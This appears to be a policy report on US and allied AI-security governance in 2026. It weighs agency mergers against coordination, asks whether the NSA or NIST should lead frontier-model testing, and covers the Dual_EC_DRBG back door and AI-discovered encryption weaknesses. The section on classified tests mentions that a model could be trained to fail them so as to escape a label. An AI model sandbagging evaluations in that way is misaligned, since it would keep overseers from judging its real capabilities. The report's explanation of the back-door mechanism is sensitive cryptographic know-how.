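The other large American reform after 2001 created the Department of Homeland Security. Congress passed the law in November 2002, and the department began work early the next year. According to a Hoover Institution article, it combined 22 agencies and 200,000 employees. Freeman and Rossi refer to more than forty agencies, which appears to be the number that had some homeland security work before the merger.

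GAO put the new department on its list of high-risk government programmes in January 2003, weeks before most of its agencies joined. It was concerned about the size of the task and the management problems the agencies brought with them. GAO's work on other large reorganisations suggested that such a change could take five to seven years. In 2013 GAO narrowed its concern to the department's management, and in 2025 parts of that management were still on the list.

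The merger did not end disputes over who did what. In 2009 GAO found that arrangements between the department and the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had stayed in the Justice Department, could lead to duplicate drug investigations and put officers at risk. The response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 also drew criticism for poor coordination, although the national disaster agency was by then part of the department. Freeman and Rossi call it "highly debatable" whether the merger improved efficiency or effectiveness, and argue that mergers can turn a problem between agencies into a problem inside one.

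Congress did not simplify its own oversight when it merged agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, so those agencies can still receive conflicting instructions from different committees. Congress also had to reorganise the department's cyber security work in 2018, when it created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

This precedent is strong evidence against putting all six AI security tasks into one new department. It is much weaker evidence against a testing institute, which might need only a few hundred people and would not have to absorb border guards or disaster relief. Smaller mergers of cyber agencies in Britain, Singapore and Australia went better. Nobody can know how the 22 agencies would have performed if Congress had kept them separate. Eurasia Review's *Intelligence Gathering And Reform*, which looks back after ten years, judges the merged department's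 record mixed rather than bad.

Large mergers are also hard to repeat. Freeman and Rossi think only the sense of emergency after the attacks made this one possible. In calmer times, agencies, congressional committees and interest groups usually defend the arrangements they know. Congress decided against merging financial regulators in 2010 and soon afterwards left food safety divided among agencies. A campaign for a full AI security agency could delay simpler improvements for years and still fail.

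### How separate agencies can work together

A coordinator can reduce confusion between agencies without merging them. Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Centralization and Coordination in National Intelligence after 9/11*, distinguish how many bodies have authority from how closely those bodies work together, two questions that people often confuse. Three separate agencies can share more information with each other than two offices of the same department do.

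Freeman and Rossi group the tools of coordination into four kinds.

| Tool | How it works | American example | Possible use in AI security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | One agency asks another before it decides | Federal agencies consult wildlife agencies about projects that could harm protected species | The NSA asks NIST before it labels a model |
| Written agreement | Agencies set out who will do what | Food safety agencies have signed dozens of agreements | CISA and the NSA agree who warns a hospital |
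| Joint rules | Agencies write one set of rules together | The environment and road safety agencies issued joint standards for cars | Bank and hospital regulators set the same rules for AI agents |
| Central review | The president's staff settle differences | White House offices review draft rules | A coordinator decides which agency tests a model |

Whether consultation makes any difference depends on what the law requires. The pesticide law only provides that the environment agency "may consult" others, which probably changes little. Under the much stronger Endangered Species Act, an agency that ignores the wildlife experts' advice about a project may face penalties and lose in court, so the advice can work almost like a veto. Between these extremes, a law can require an agency to respond publicly to another agency's comments or to follow its recommendation unless there is a good reason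 not to.

The consultation duties in President Trump's June 2026 order are fairly weak by this standard. The NSA's director doesn't have to respond publicly to other officials' advice, or to consult NIST about individual models. An amendment could give NIST a right to comment and require the director to explain any disagreement in writing. Congress could receive the explanation privately if it contained secrets. This would keep a single decision-maker while making it harder for the director to ignore the main civilian testing centre.

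Written agreements are easier to make, but they can pile up. A 2010 newspaper article that Freeman and Rossi quote counted 71 agreements on food safety and still described dangerous gaps. Freeman and Rossi want agencies to make such agreements easier to find and to track how much the whole effort costs. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, based its recommendations on Freeman and Rossi's research.

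Companies would benefit most directly from joint rules. An insurer that owns hospitals could follow one set of requirements for its AI agents instead of comparing two. Singapore's two agencies moved partway towards joint rules in their documents on agents.

Informal cooperation matters too. For about 25 years, officials from several American departments met over lunch to discuss common problems in making rules. Freeman and Rossi attribute the group's success to its informality and institutional memory. Such groups cost little to run and can settle many small disputes, but they depend on people staying in their jobs, and a company or hospital can't appeal to them.

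### A testing group without a firm mandate

The United States tried a coordinated approach to model testing in November 2024. NIST's centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) group. Its first members came from the National Institutes of Health and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, including the NSA, ten national laboratories and CISA. They planned to share experts and equipment, develop new tests and jointly examine models for nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks.

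The design made good use of divided expertise. A NIST researcher can test whether a model answers a question about nuclear weapons, but may need a specialist at an energy laboratory, who has the necessary knowledge and clearance, to tell whether the answer would work. The group gave developers access to this knowledge through one civilian office, without moving the laboratories or the intelligence agencies.

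The group was weak because it rested on an administrative decision, and no law set its duties or budget. When the administration renamed NIST's centre in June 2025, the centre kept the job of working with other departments. A year later, Trump's order gave the lead on measuring hacking ability to two of the group's members, the NSA and CISA, and to Treasury, which had not been a member. NIST, which had chaired the work, became one of the bodies consulted. The order did not dissolve the group, and it left open who should lead on the nuclear, chemical and biological tests. After these changes, developers no longer had the clear arrangement that had made the group useful.

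On 13 October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the armed services subcommittee on cyber security, asked for something close to the original design. They wrote to Jay Clayton, chair of the White House task force, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. They wanted a national response built on standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*.

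The letter proposes strengthening existing agencies rather than creating a new one. NIST and its centre would speed up their work on standards. The centre, the Energy Department and its laboratories would be able to test models independently for serious national security risks, and qualified private testers would add to their work. That would give the country some of the backup that Landau recommended, provided the testers did not all rely on the same methods.

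The senators also wanted the administration to ensure that NIST's centre had enough money and technical expertise. This was a reasonable request for such a small office, but Congress sets the centre's budget. The letter is evidence that both parties can support a coordinated approach, though it did not impose a duty on any of the agencies it named.

### Coordinators without budgets or command

Critics of coordination say that a coordinator can call meetings but can't make agencies spend money or follow orders. The Director of National Intelligence is a useful test, because Congress gave the post more authority than most coordinators have. The director had some control over the budgets and staff of 16 intelligence agencies, but still had to negotiate with the Defense Department over its intelligence units. Eurasia Review described the results as mixed after a decade. It was more positive about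 the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together people and information from different agencies to work on one problem.

Clayton now has this difficulty in both of his roles. As Director of National Intelligence, he has some authority over the NSA's budget but none over NIST or CISA. As chair of the task force, he can ask all three to cooperate and take a dispute to the president. That works when the president is interested and has time. It is less useful for a dispute over which agency should warn a few hundred clinics, because officials don't want to take such a dispute to the president.

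But a coordinator doesn't need to command every agency. The Endangered Species Act shows that a legal duty to consult an adviser can influence an agency even if the adviser doesn't control it. A coordinator could similarly have the right to see what each agency is testing, set a deadline for settling disputes and decide which agency leads if they can't agree. These powers would cost little and would leave experts where they are. The courts would probably be reluctant to enforce such duties in classified matters, so a congressional committee would have to check whether the agencies complied.

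The legal scholar Bijal Shah argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* (2018) that writing coordination into law can blur who is accountable within the executive and weaken the president's control of agencies. That could happen in AI security if a law required five agencies to decide together. A better law would assign each decision to one agency and specify whom it must consult, so that it was clear who was accountable.

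Even a strong coordinator can only organise powers that somebody already has. Australia had a coordinator at the time of the Medicare incident. Better coordination might have helped officials understand the case sooner once OpenAI told them about it, but could not have made the company tell them earlier.

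## Whether an intelligence agency or a civilian body should lead

People who want one agency in charge of AI security, or just of model testing, disagree about what kind of agency it should be. The United States lets the head of an intelligence agency label frontier models, while Britain and Australia test them in civilian institutes.

### What an intelligence agency knows

A signals intelligence agency can learn of foreign spying early and use that knowledge to help AI companies protect their models. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the NSA's recent work with them on this. The same knowledge can improve tests of the models. A civilian tester has to guess which attacks matter most, whereas the NSA can check whether a model would help a known foreign group get past an obstacle that has held it up.

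*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them and to handle a sudden encryption crisis. That is probably too strong, because the Energy Department's laboratories also have cleared specialists, and Britain's civilian institute tests frontier models. But tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters, while NIST's testing centre is tiny, so a president who wanted a capable tester within months would have few alternatives.

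An intelligence agency can also test a model's hacking ability without publishing details that would help attackers. A realistic test may use a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, or copy the layout of a real military network. A civilian office that published its methods would have to leave such material out, so its test might miss what the model could do.

The NSA wants to use these advantages widely. Its deputy director said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to every AI model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

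### What a civilian body can show

Outsiders can check a civilian body's methods. The UK AISI, for instance, disclosed a setup error in its Zero Energy test, so readers could judge how much it mattered. If a similar error occurred in a classified test, a developer might lose months over a mistake it had no way to discover.

Companies also have reasons to trust a civilian tester more. A developer that gives an unreleased model to a code-breaking agency can't be sure the agency will use it only for testing. The problem is worse for foreign developers. Ropes & Gray warned that sending a model to an American intelligence agency for secret evaluation could raise national security concerns in the developer's own country. A French company, for example, might need permission from its government, which might well refuse.

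The strongest argument for a civilian body is that an intelligence agency has mixed motives. The NSA (2026) describes its work as covering both foreign signals intelligence and cyber security, so it can either report a software flaw or use it to spy. The United States makes this choice through an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The commerce and homeland security departments take part, but the NSA runs the secretariat. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian considers the process biased (2026, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

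The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows a risk of putting an intelligence agency in charge. It spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly used for spying for more than five years. A civilian agency that found the flaw would have had no reason to delay telling Microsoft, but the NSA did so only after it learned that somebody had stolen its attack tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and many organisations had still not installed it when the attack came in May.

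### A test that developers can't see

Trump's June 2026 order combined a voluntary programme with a classified benchmark. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank: "You can decline the program. You can’t decline the label." Officials can assess a model whether or not its developer cooperates.

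Federal agencies normally publish draft standards and invite comments, which lets outsiders catch mistakes. Ropes & Gray point out that the NSA's criteria will not go through this process, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold.

There are good reasons to keep at least the test questions secret. A developer that had seen them could train its model to do well, or to fail and so avoid the label. The questions might also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. Even a list of scores could help a foreign intelligence service decide which model to steal.

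Those reasons don't justify keeping everything secret. The NSA could publish the kinds of skill it measures, some retired questions and its rate of false alarms, just as schools publish a syllabus and past papers but not next year's exam. Cleared employees of the developer could see their own model's result, and an Energy Department laboratory could repeat a disputed test, though the order doesn't require any of these disclosures or checks.

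The order provides no appeal against the label and attaches no compulsory consequences to it. But developers had seen the government force two Anthropic models offline in June. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but names none of the models. If he is right, the lack of an appeal matters because a mistaken result could harm a developer much more than the order suggests.

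### The NSA's early help with encryption

NIST and the NSA have worked together on encryption for about 50 years, which provides evidence of how a civilian body fares when an intelligence agency advises it. In the 1970s NIST's predecessor asked the NSA to help assess an IBM cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard. Critics suspected that unexplained tables of numbers in the design hid a back door, a deliberate weakness that would let its maker break the encryption.

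The tables turned out to protect users. Around 1990, academics published a powerful new way to attack ciphers and found that this one resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers and the NSA had already known about the attack, and the NSA had asked the designers to keep it secret. The agency had helped to protect the cipher against this attack, but it had also persuaded IBM to accept a short key, which left the cipher open to anyone who could afford enough hardware. In 1998 campaigners built a machine that found such a key in less than three days.

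### How Dual_EC_DRBG worked

The worst episode involved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. An eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can often work out the keys and read the messages.

The generator uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy to do but, on a well-chosen curve, extremely hard to reverse. The standard supplied two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, and the generator kept a secret number, *s*. To produce output, it took two steps:

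1. It multiplied *P* by *s* and used the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new secret number, *t*.
2. It multiplied *Q* by *t*, removed 16 bits from the horizontal coordinate of the result and released the rest.

Somebody who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can see one output and predict everything that follows. They try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, one of which gives the point *tQ*. Multiplying that point by *d* gives *d*(*tQ*) = *t*(*dQ*) = *tP*, and the horizontal coordinate of *tP* is the generator's next secret number. For anyone else, finding *d* is as hard as breaking the curve, but whoever chose the two points could have kept *d*.

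The NSA supplied the points. In 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where *Q* had come from. According to emails NIST later released, a colleague on the project replied that *Q* was in essence the public half of a key pair, and that the NSA had stopped him from publicly discussing another way to generate *Q*. NIST still made the generator one of four options in a 2006 standard, although it was far slower than the others and researchers had found a small bias in its output. The standard described how users could generate their own points, but products that needed government certification had to use the official ones.

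In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed publicly how the back door could work. They did not accuse anyone of building one, and NIST left the generator in the standard for another six years.

### What leaked in 2013 and what NIST's reviewers recommended

In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica published stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, that worked partly to make commercial encryption easier for the agency to exploit. The New York Times reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in 2014 it dropped the generator from its draft of a revised standard.

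Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product. The NSA has never publicly admitted building a back door, though its former research director wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop the generator after 2007 was regrettable.

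Others could use the weakness too. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks found that someone had secretly altered its firewall software. Researchers worked out that the intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q*, probably with a point whose secret number the intruder knew. The intruder needed to change only a few dozen bytes because the rest of the mechanism was already there.

NIST asked seven outside experts to review its work on encryption standards. One of them, the cryptographer Ron Rivest, concluded that the generator almost certainly contained a back door for the NSA. In July 2014 NIST's advisory committee drew on the experts' reports to recommend that NIST hire more cryptographers, develop standards openly and work more closely with academics. The committee said NIST could still consult the NSA, as the law requires in some cases, but had to be able to assess the NSA's advice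 and reject it.

This history supports the argument about motives, but it also shows that putting a civilian body in charge isn't enough. Although NIST had the formal authority to refuse Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006, it lacked the confidence, and perhaps the staff, to overrule an agency that knew more.

NIST did better when it ran public competitions. In 2000 it chose its current main cipher, designed by two Belgians, from 15 entries. In 2016 it invited proposals for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to survive attacks by future quantum computers. Outsiders broke two of the leading candidates in 2022, before NIST had standardised either. They used ordinary computers, and one attack took an hour and the other a weekend.

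### The unexplained seeds

The NSA also supplied the numbers for the elliptic curves in a standard that NIST adopted in 2000. One of those curves, P-256, now protects much of the internet. To make each curve, a program scrambled a starting number, called a seed, so that nobody could directly choose a curve with a known defect. But if the NSA had secretly known of a weakness in one curve in a million, it could have tried millions of seeds until it found a weak curve. It never explained where the seeds came from, and after 2013 more people suspected that it had done this.

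Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that an internal model had found how the curves' seeds were made in less than half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. People had spent years trying jokes and phrases because an NSA employee remembered making the seeds that way. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

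The finding makes a back door in these curves much less plausible, because someone searching for a weak curve would probably have wanted far more seeds than the clock allowed. The finding doesn't rule out that the NSA tried many starting times. Still, the agency seems to have done nothing wrong, and people distrusted it for more than 20 years partly because it hadn't kept or published a simple explanation.

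### Two sets of results in late 2026

A month and a half later, AI companies' work on encryption tested the same agencies in practice. Much of the public confusion came from people mixing up two sets of results.

Anthropic published the first set on 30 November. It concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards, and included a theoretical attack using a quantum computer. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin implies that the attack is impractical because it would need an impossibly large quantum computer. The attack suggests that one family of lattice methods is weaker than another, but it doesn't break the standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that the NSA had announced no plan to abandon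 the affected standard it uses.

The companies have withheld the second set. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or exact dates.

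Outsiders have tried to infer which algorithms are weak from the NSA's guidance. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) looked at which methods the agency told its customers to remove and which it still tolerated. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought, while RSA, an older method, might be adequate for now. Bellovin found this the best reading he had seen. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

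Nobody with access to the findings has confirmed Valsorda's inference. If it is right, the NSA's seeds are not the cause, because his list includes Curve25519, which an academic designed without them.

### What each agency could say

| Who spoke | Main audience | What they said | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | Owners and suppliers of national security systems | AI companies' discoveries affect some encryption in use, so move to post-quantum methods immediately | Which discoveries, and who made them |
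| NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office, 2 December | The public | There is no immediate and widespread threat | Which algorithms are weak |
| NIST, 3 December | Public and private organisations | The post-quantum standards are sound, so move to them faster | Anything specific about the withheld findings |
| NCSC, 3 December | Journalists and British organisations | The discovery is new, valid and separate from the lattice papers | The algorithms, and whether the threat involves quantum computers |

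The NSA's warning sounded more alarming than the joint statement reported the same day in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), largely because the two had different audiences. Bellovin points out that the NSA protects information that may have to stay secret for 75 years. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a better attack. This hardly matters for most people's shopping, but hospital records can remain sensitive for a patient's whole life, so a hospital's security needs are closer to those of the NSA's customers than to a shop's. The NSA's release mentioned critical infrastructure but was not written for hospitals.

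NIST sets the civilian standards, so it was the natural body to advise civilian organisations. It said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). Soghoian argues that this statement probably referred only to the published lattice papers, and notes that NIST did not link to it from its home page. VandeHei reports that the companies had told both NIST's testing centre and the NSA about their progress, but it isn't clear how much NIST's own cryptographers knew. NIST may have said little because it knew little or because the details were classified. Either way, a hospital that asked NIST which algorithm to replace first would not have got an answer.

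Britain's NCSC had access to the discovery because it belongs to an intelligence agency, and a purely civilian British agency might not have been told about it. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said more publicly than NIST had about whether the discovery was genuine, but said that questions about who made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The NCSC also published *Cryptographic agility* (2026), which advised organisations to prepare for faster changes in encryption.

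Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for it publicly. Yet he also says that the NSA, which many cryptographers regard as hostile, had been the most useful source of technical information. Secrecy still had drawbacks. Johnson describes fears that banks were days or weeks from exposure, and Soghoian worries that organisations will rush to replace their encryption and break important systems.

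### The reported request to stop the research

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on encryption. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. Reuters then reported that Google had also stopped (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). One of Reuters' two anonymous sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

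The sources also described rules that the NSA had proposed to the companies. Researchers doing sensitive work would need security clearances, ordinary customers would find it harder to use AI against encryption, and the NSA might get a "first look" at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American encryption technology.

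The case for a pause is that a new attack is dangerous as soon as somebody writes it down. VandeHei reports that officials feared China could steal the companies' work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research happened and who saw the results. The argument is strongest for a short pause while the companies improve their security and their customers replace the weakest encryption.

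The case is much weaker for lasting controls. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their statement and added that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) found that other companies and independent experts worried that controls would damage national security. A Reuters source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

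The "first look" is the most troubling proposal because it would give a code-breaking agency early notice of new ways to break codes. The NSA warned the public in this case, and VandeHei says it did so sooner than the companies had expected. That counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the findings for itself. But the companies have not said exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the NSA waited or whether it already knew about them.

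On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). DiMolfetta reported the same day that the agency had not said whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research. A company can't appeal against a request that the NSA neither confirms nor withdraws, and Congress can't easily judge whether such a request was reasonable.

### A civilian lead with access to secrets

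The evidence supports having a civilian body make decisions about companies and advise the public, if it has enough experts with security clearances to understand the intelligence agency's information. The NSA would still pass on warnings about foreign spies and run the tests that have to stay secret. It would not make the final decision on a commercial model or see a company's findings before the civilian body did.

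This would move the final decision on covered frontier models from the NSA's director to the head of NIST, who would see the classified results and could ask another laboratory to repeat a test. Companies would report weaknesses in encryption to both agencies at the same time. If the NSA wanted to delay a public warning, it would have to persuade someone whose job is to protect the people using the encryption.

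NIST could not take on this role with its testing centre in its present state. Giving it the role without the staff to carry it out would put it back where it was in 2006, when it had the authority to say no but depended on the NSA to tell it whether it should.

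## Whether divided responsibility slows or weakens the response to a new threat

Critics of divided responsibility expect it to slow the response to a threat, because several agencies have to notice the threat, agree on what it means and decide who will act. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 allows a rough test of that claim, because the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore all had the same public news and each had to decide what to tell its hospitals, banks and ministries.

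### The response day by day

| Date (2026) | Days elapsed | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | | Anthropic announces the model |
| 9 April | 2 | Australia | ASD publishes its first advice |
| 13 April | 6 | UK | UK AISI publishes its first test results |
| 15 April | 8 | Singapore | Cyber Security Agency publishes an advisory |
| 16 April | 9 | UK | Government sends an open letter to business leaders |
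| 30 April | 23 | Australia | ASD updates its advice |
| 1 May | 24 | US, UK, Australia and two allies | Cyber agencies issue joint guidance on AI agents |
| 5 May | 28 | US | NIST's testing centre announces agreements with three more developers |
| 5 May | 28 | Singapore | Cyber Security Agency writes to the boards that own critical systems |
| 1 June at the latest | 55 | Australia | Home Affairs issues its protective security advisory |
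| 2 June | 56 | US | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 10 June | 64 | US | CISA issues a binding directive on repairing flaws |
| 22 June | 76 | US, UK, Australia and two allies | Heads of the cyber agencies issue a joint statement |
| 29 July | 113 | Singapore | A new code for critical systems takes effect |

On four measures, the countries compare as follows.

| Measure | Australia | UK | Singapore | US |
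|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public advice | Day 2 | Day 6 | Day 8 | Day 64, or day 24 if the guidance on agents counts |
| First test of its own | None known | Results on day 6 | None by day 28 | Reportedly under way by day 14 |
| First new binding duty | Day 55 at the latest, if the advisory counts | None known | Day 113, though most duties start on day 478 | Day 64, with 180 days to comply |
| Contradictions between its agencies | One, more apparent than real | None evident | None evident | A serious one, over whether to use the company's models |

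### Why some advice came so quickly

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) could publish on the second day because it was already responsible for this work. Its first advice (ASD, 2026) cited Anthropic's announcement and a recent post by Britain's NCSC, and otherwise drew on security standards ASD already maintained. The advice, which ASD could write without access to the model, told organisations to disconnect systems that didn't need to be online, replace software that vendors no longer supported and install updates every day.

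Home Affairs took much longer to issue its advisory for government departments. GovTech Review's *Getting the basics right* (2026) reported the release on 1 June, so Home Affairs may have been repeating ASD's advice as much as 53 days later. That fits the critics' claim, but the delay probably did little harm, since ASD had written its April advice for government as well as companies. According to the law firm Allens (2026), APRA, the regulator that supervises banks and insurers, also wrote that firms' security testing and repairs were not keeping pace with the threat. The companies regulator, ASIC, sent a similar letter. An Australian bank therefore received broadly the same message from at least three official bodies.

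Singapore's first public advice was more practical than Australia's. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) told organisations to require a second proof of identity from administrators, take exposed test systems offline and close dormant accounts. Three headings in its longer-term advice nearly match those ASD published six days earlier. The Singaporean agency may have saved time by borrowing from ASD, or both may have used the same older material. The Monetary Authority gave banks matching advice and said it was coordinating with the Cyber Security Agency, according to The Straits Times' *Cybersecurity alert in Spore as Claude maker Anthropic tests new AI model*.

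The United States was the slowest to respond, although the model came from an American company. CISA's first advice to the public about AI-assisted attackers appears to have come on 10 June, when it urged companies to follow an order it had just given federal agencies. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's public bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), is dated 28 April, six weeks earlier. The NSA lists no AI publication between December 2025 and the joint statement of 22 June, but its list omits the May guidance on AI agents that it helped to write.

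Divided responsibility explains some of the delay. The White House's cyber office led the early calls with industry, and one industry source said companies found it harder to know whom to share threat information with, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Another described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". CISA's lack of access to the model doesn't explain the delay, because Singapore's government had no access either, and Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

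But CISA was already short of staff, had no permanent director and had not replaced its chief AI officer. The source who complained about information sharing blamed the staff cuts and the agency's uncertain future. Australia also divides the work, yet ASD published within two days, so CISA's own problems probably matter more here than the number of agencies sharing the work.

### One test and its readers abroad

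Britain was the only one of the four countries to publish test results for the model in the first week. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin dates the UK AISI's results to 13 April. Anthropic had given the institute early access, so the six days it took to publish don't show how long the testing lasted. Still, a country without a testing team could have done little with the same access.

Australia depended on the British results. In its update of 30 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called them the first independent assessment and combined them with other evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used the model to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in a single release. Researchers had also used cheap open models to reproduce many of the model's techniques for finding flaws. The directorate concluded that organisations could no longer safely assume attackers would be many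 months behind the frontier.

ASD described the British test more reassuringly than the published results justified. It wrote that the model frequently failed in segmented or more complex networks, particularly between office and industrial systems, and that existing defences therefore remained effective. The AI Security Institute had cautioned that the model's failure on its industrial range did not necessarily mean the model was weak against industrial systems, and the Institute could not say how it would do against a well-defended network. ASD may have seen private details that supported its view, but an Australian power company that relied on its summary could have felt safer than the public results warranted. A newer version of the model completed the industrial range in May.

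Singapore's MDDI (2026) told Parliament on 5 May that the government could not test the model without access, knew of no local bank that had it, and was relying on published evaluations, threat intelligence and partners with access. It described the advance as part of a continuum rather than a step change, and noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities and was more widely available. Home Affairs in Australia had called frontier AI "an anticipated step change". The disagreement was reasonable at the time, since even the UK AISI, which had tested both models, could not say whether they marked a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

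The US Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly examining Mythos Preview by 21 April. NIST's next step with a known date was the announcement of 5 May. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the new agreements would let the centre test those companies' models in classified environments. The agreements helped with future models from other developers but gave hospitals no information about Mythos Preview, which was already in the news.

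Access to the strongest models may soon matter more than how a country organises its testers. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* argued in the spring that allies might have to negotiate for these models government to government. In June the United States barred foreign access to two later Anthropic models, and on 7 July a member of Singapore's parliament asked how the country would protect itself against further restrictions (MDDI, 2026). Britain's institute tests American models by agreement, so the United States could in principle end the institute's lead in testing by withdrawing access, even if Britain's own arrangements stayed the same.

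### What the allies published together

Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their cyber agencies published two joint documents in the weeks after the announcement. Both show how cooperation between agencies can make advice more authoritative without making it faster.

The first document was *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, released on 1 May. It concerns agents that an organisation installs, mainly those built on language models, according to Digital Watch's *Joint cybersecurity agencies publish guidance on secure adoption of agentic AI*. According to CISA's summary (2026), organisations should not give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They should also manage its identity carefully, work out in advance how somebody might attack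 it, and monitor it continuously. This advice would have been useful to the Australian hospital whose agent copied patient records, but it does not explain how to prepare for an attacker with Mythos Preview. Six agencies from five countries are unlikely to have written the document in the 24 days after Anthropic's announcement, so they had probably started before it. Singapore had published its own draft on securing agents six months earlier.

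The joint statement of 22 June did address frontier models. In it, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) warned business leaders that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They asked boards to take responsibility for security and to check that their defences would work in a real incident. They also advised exposing fewer systems, installing updates faster, dealing with old software, limiting who can reach important systems and rehearsing for a breach.

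The agencies acknowledged that these actions were not new. ASD had recommended several of them on day 2, Singapore had covered most of them by day 8, and New Zealand's NCSC had published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) on day 16. A company director may take a warning more seriously when six agency heads sign it, and a multinational company benefits from getting the same advice everywhere. But a country that had waited for the joint text would have lost ten weeks. The United States needed two agencies, CISA and the NSA, to sign, while each of the other countries needed one.

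### When advice became an obligation

The United States, which has the most divided system of the three countries, issued the clearest new order. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on day 64, requires civilian agencies to rank software flaws by whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and whether it would give them control. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) reports that agencies have three days to repair the most dangerous flaws and up to 60 days for less urgent ones. Some flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. CISA cited attackers' use of AI as one reason for the directive.

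The directive followed Trump's order by eight days. CISA had probably been preparing it already, because it revises two older directives (CISA, 2026) and staff had tried the ranking on one large agency's security flaws, only 1% of which fell into the three-day group. Agencies then had 180 days to meet the new deadlines, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). That period ended on 7 December, eight months after Anthropic's announcement.

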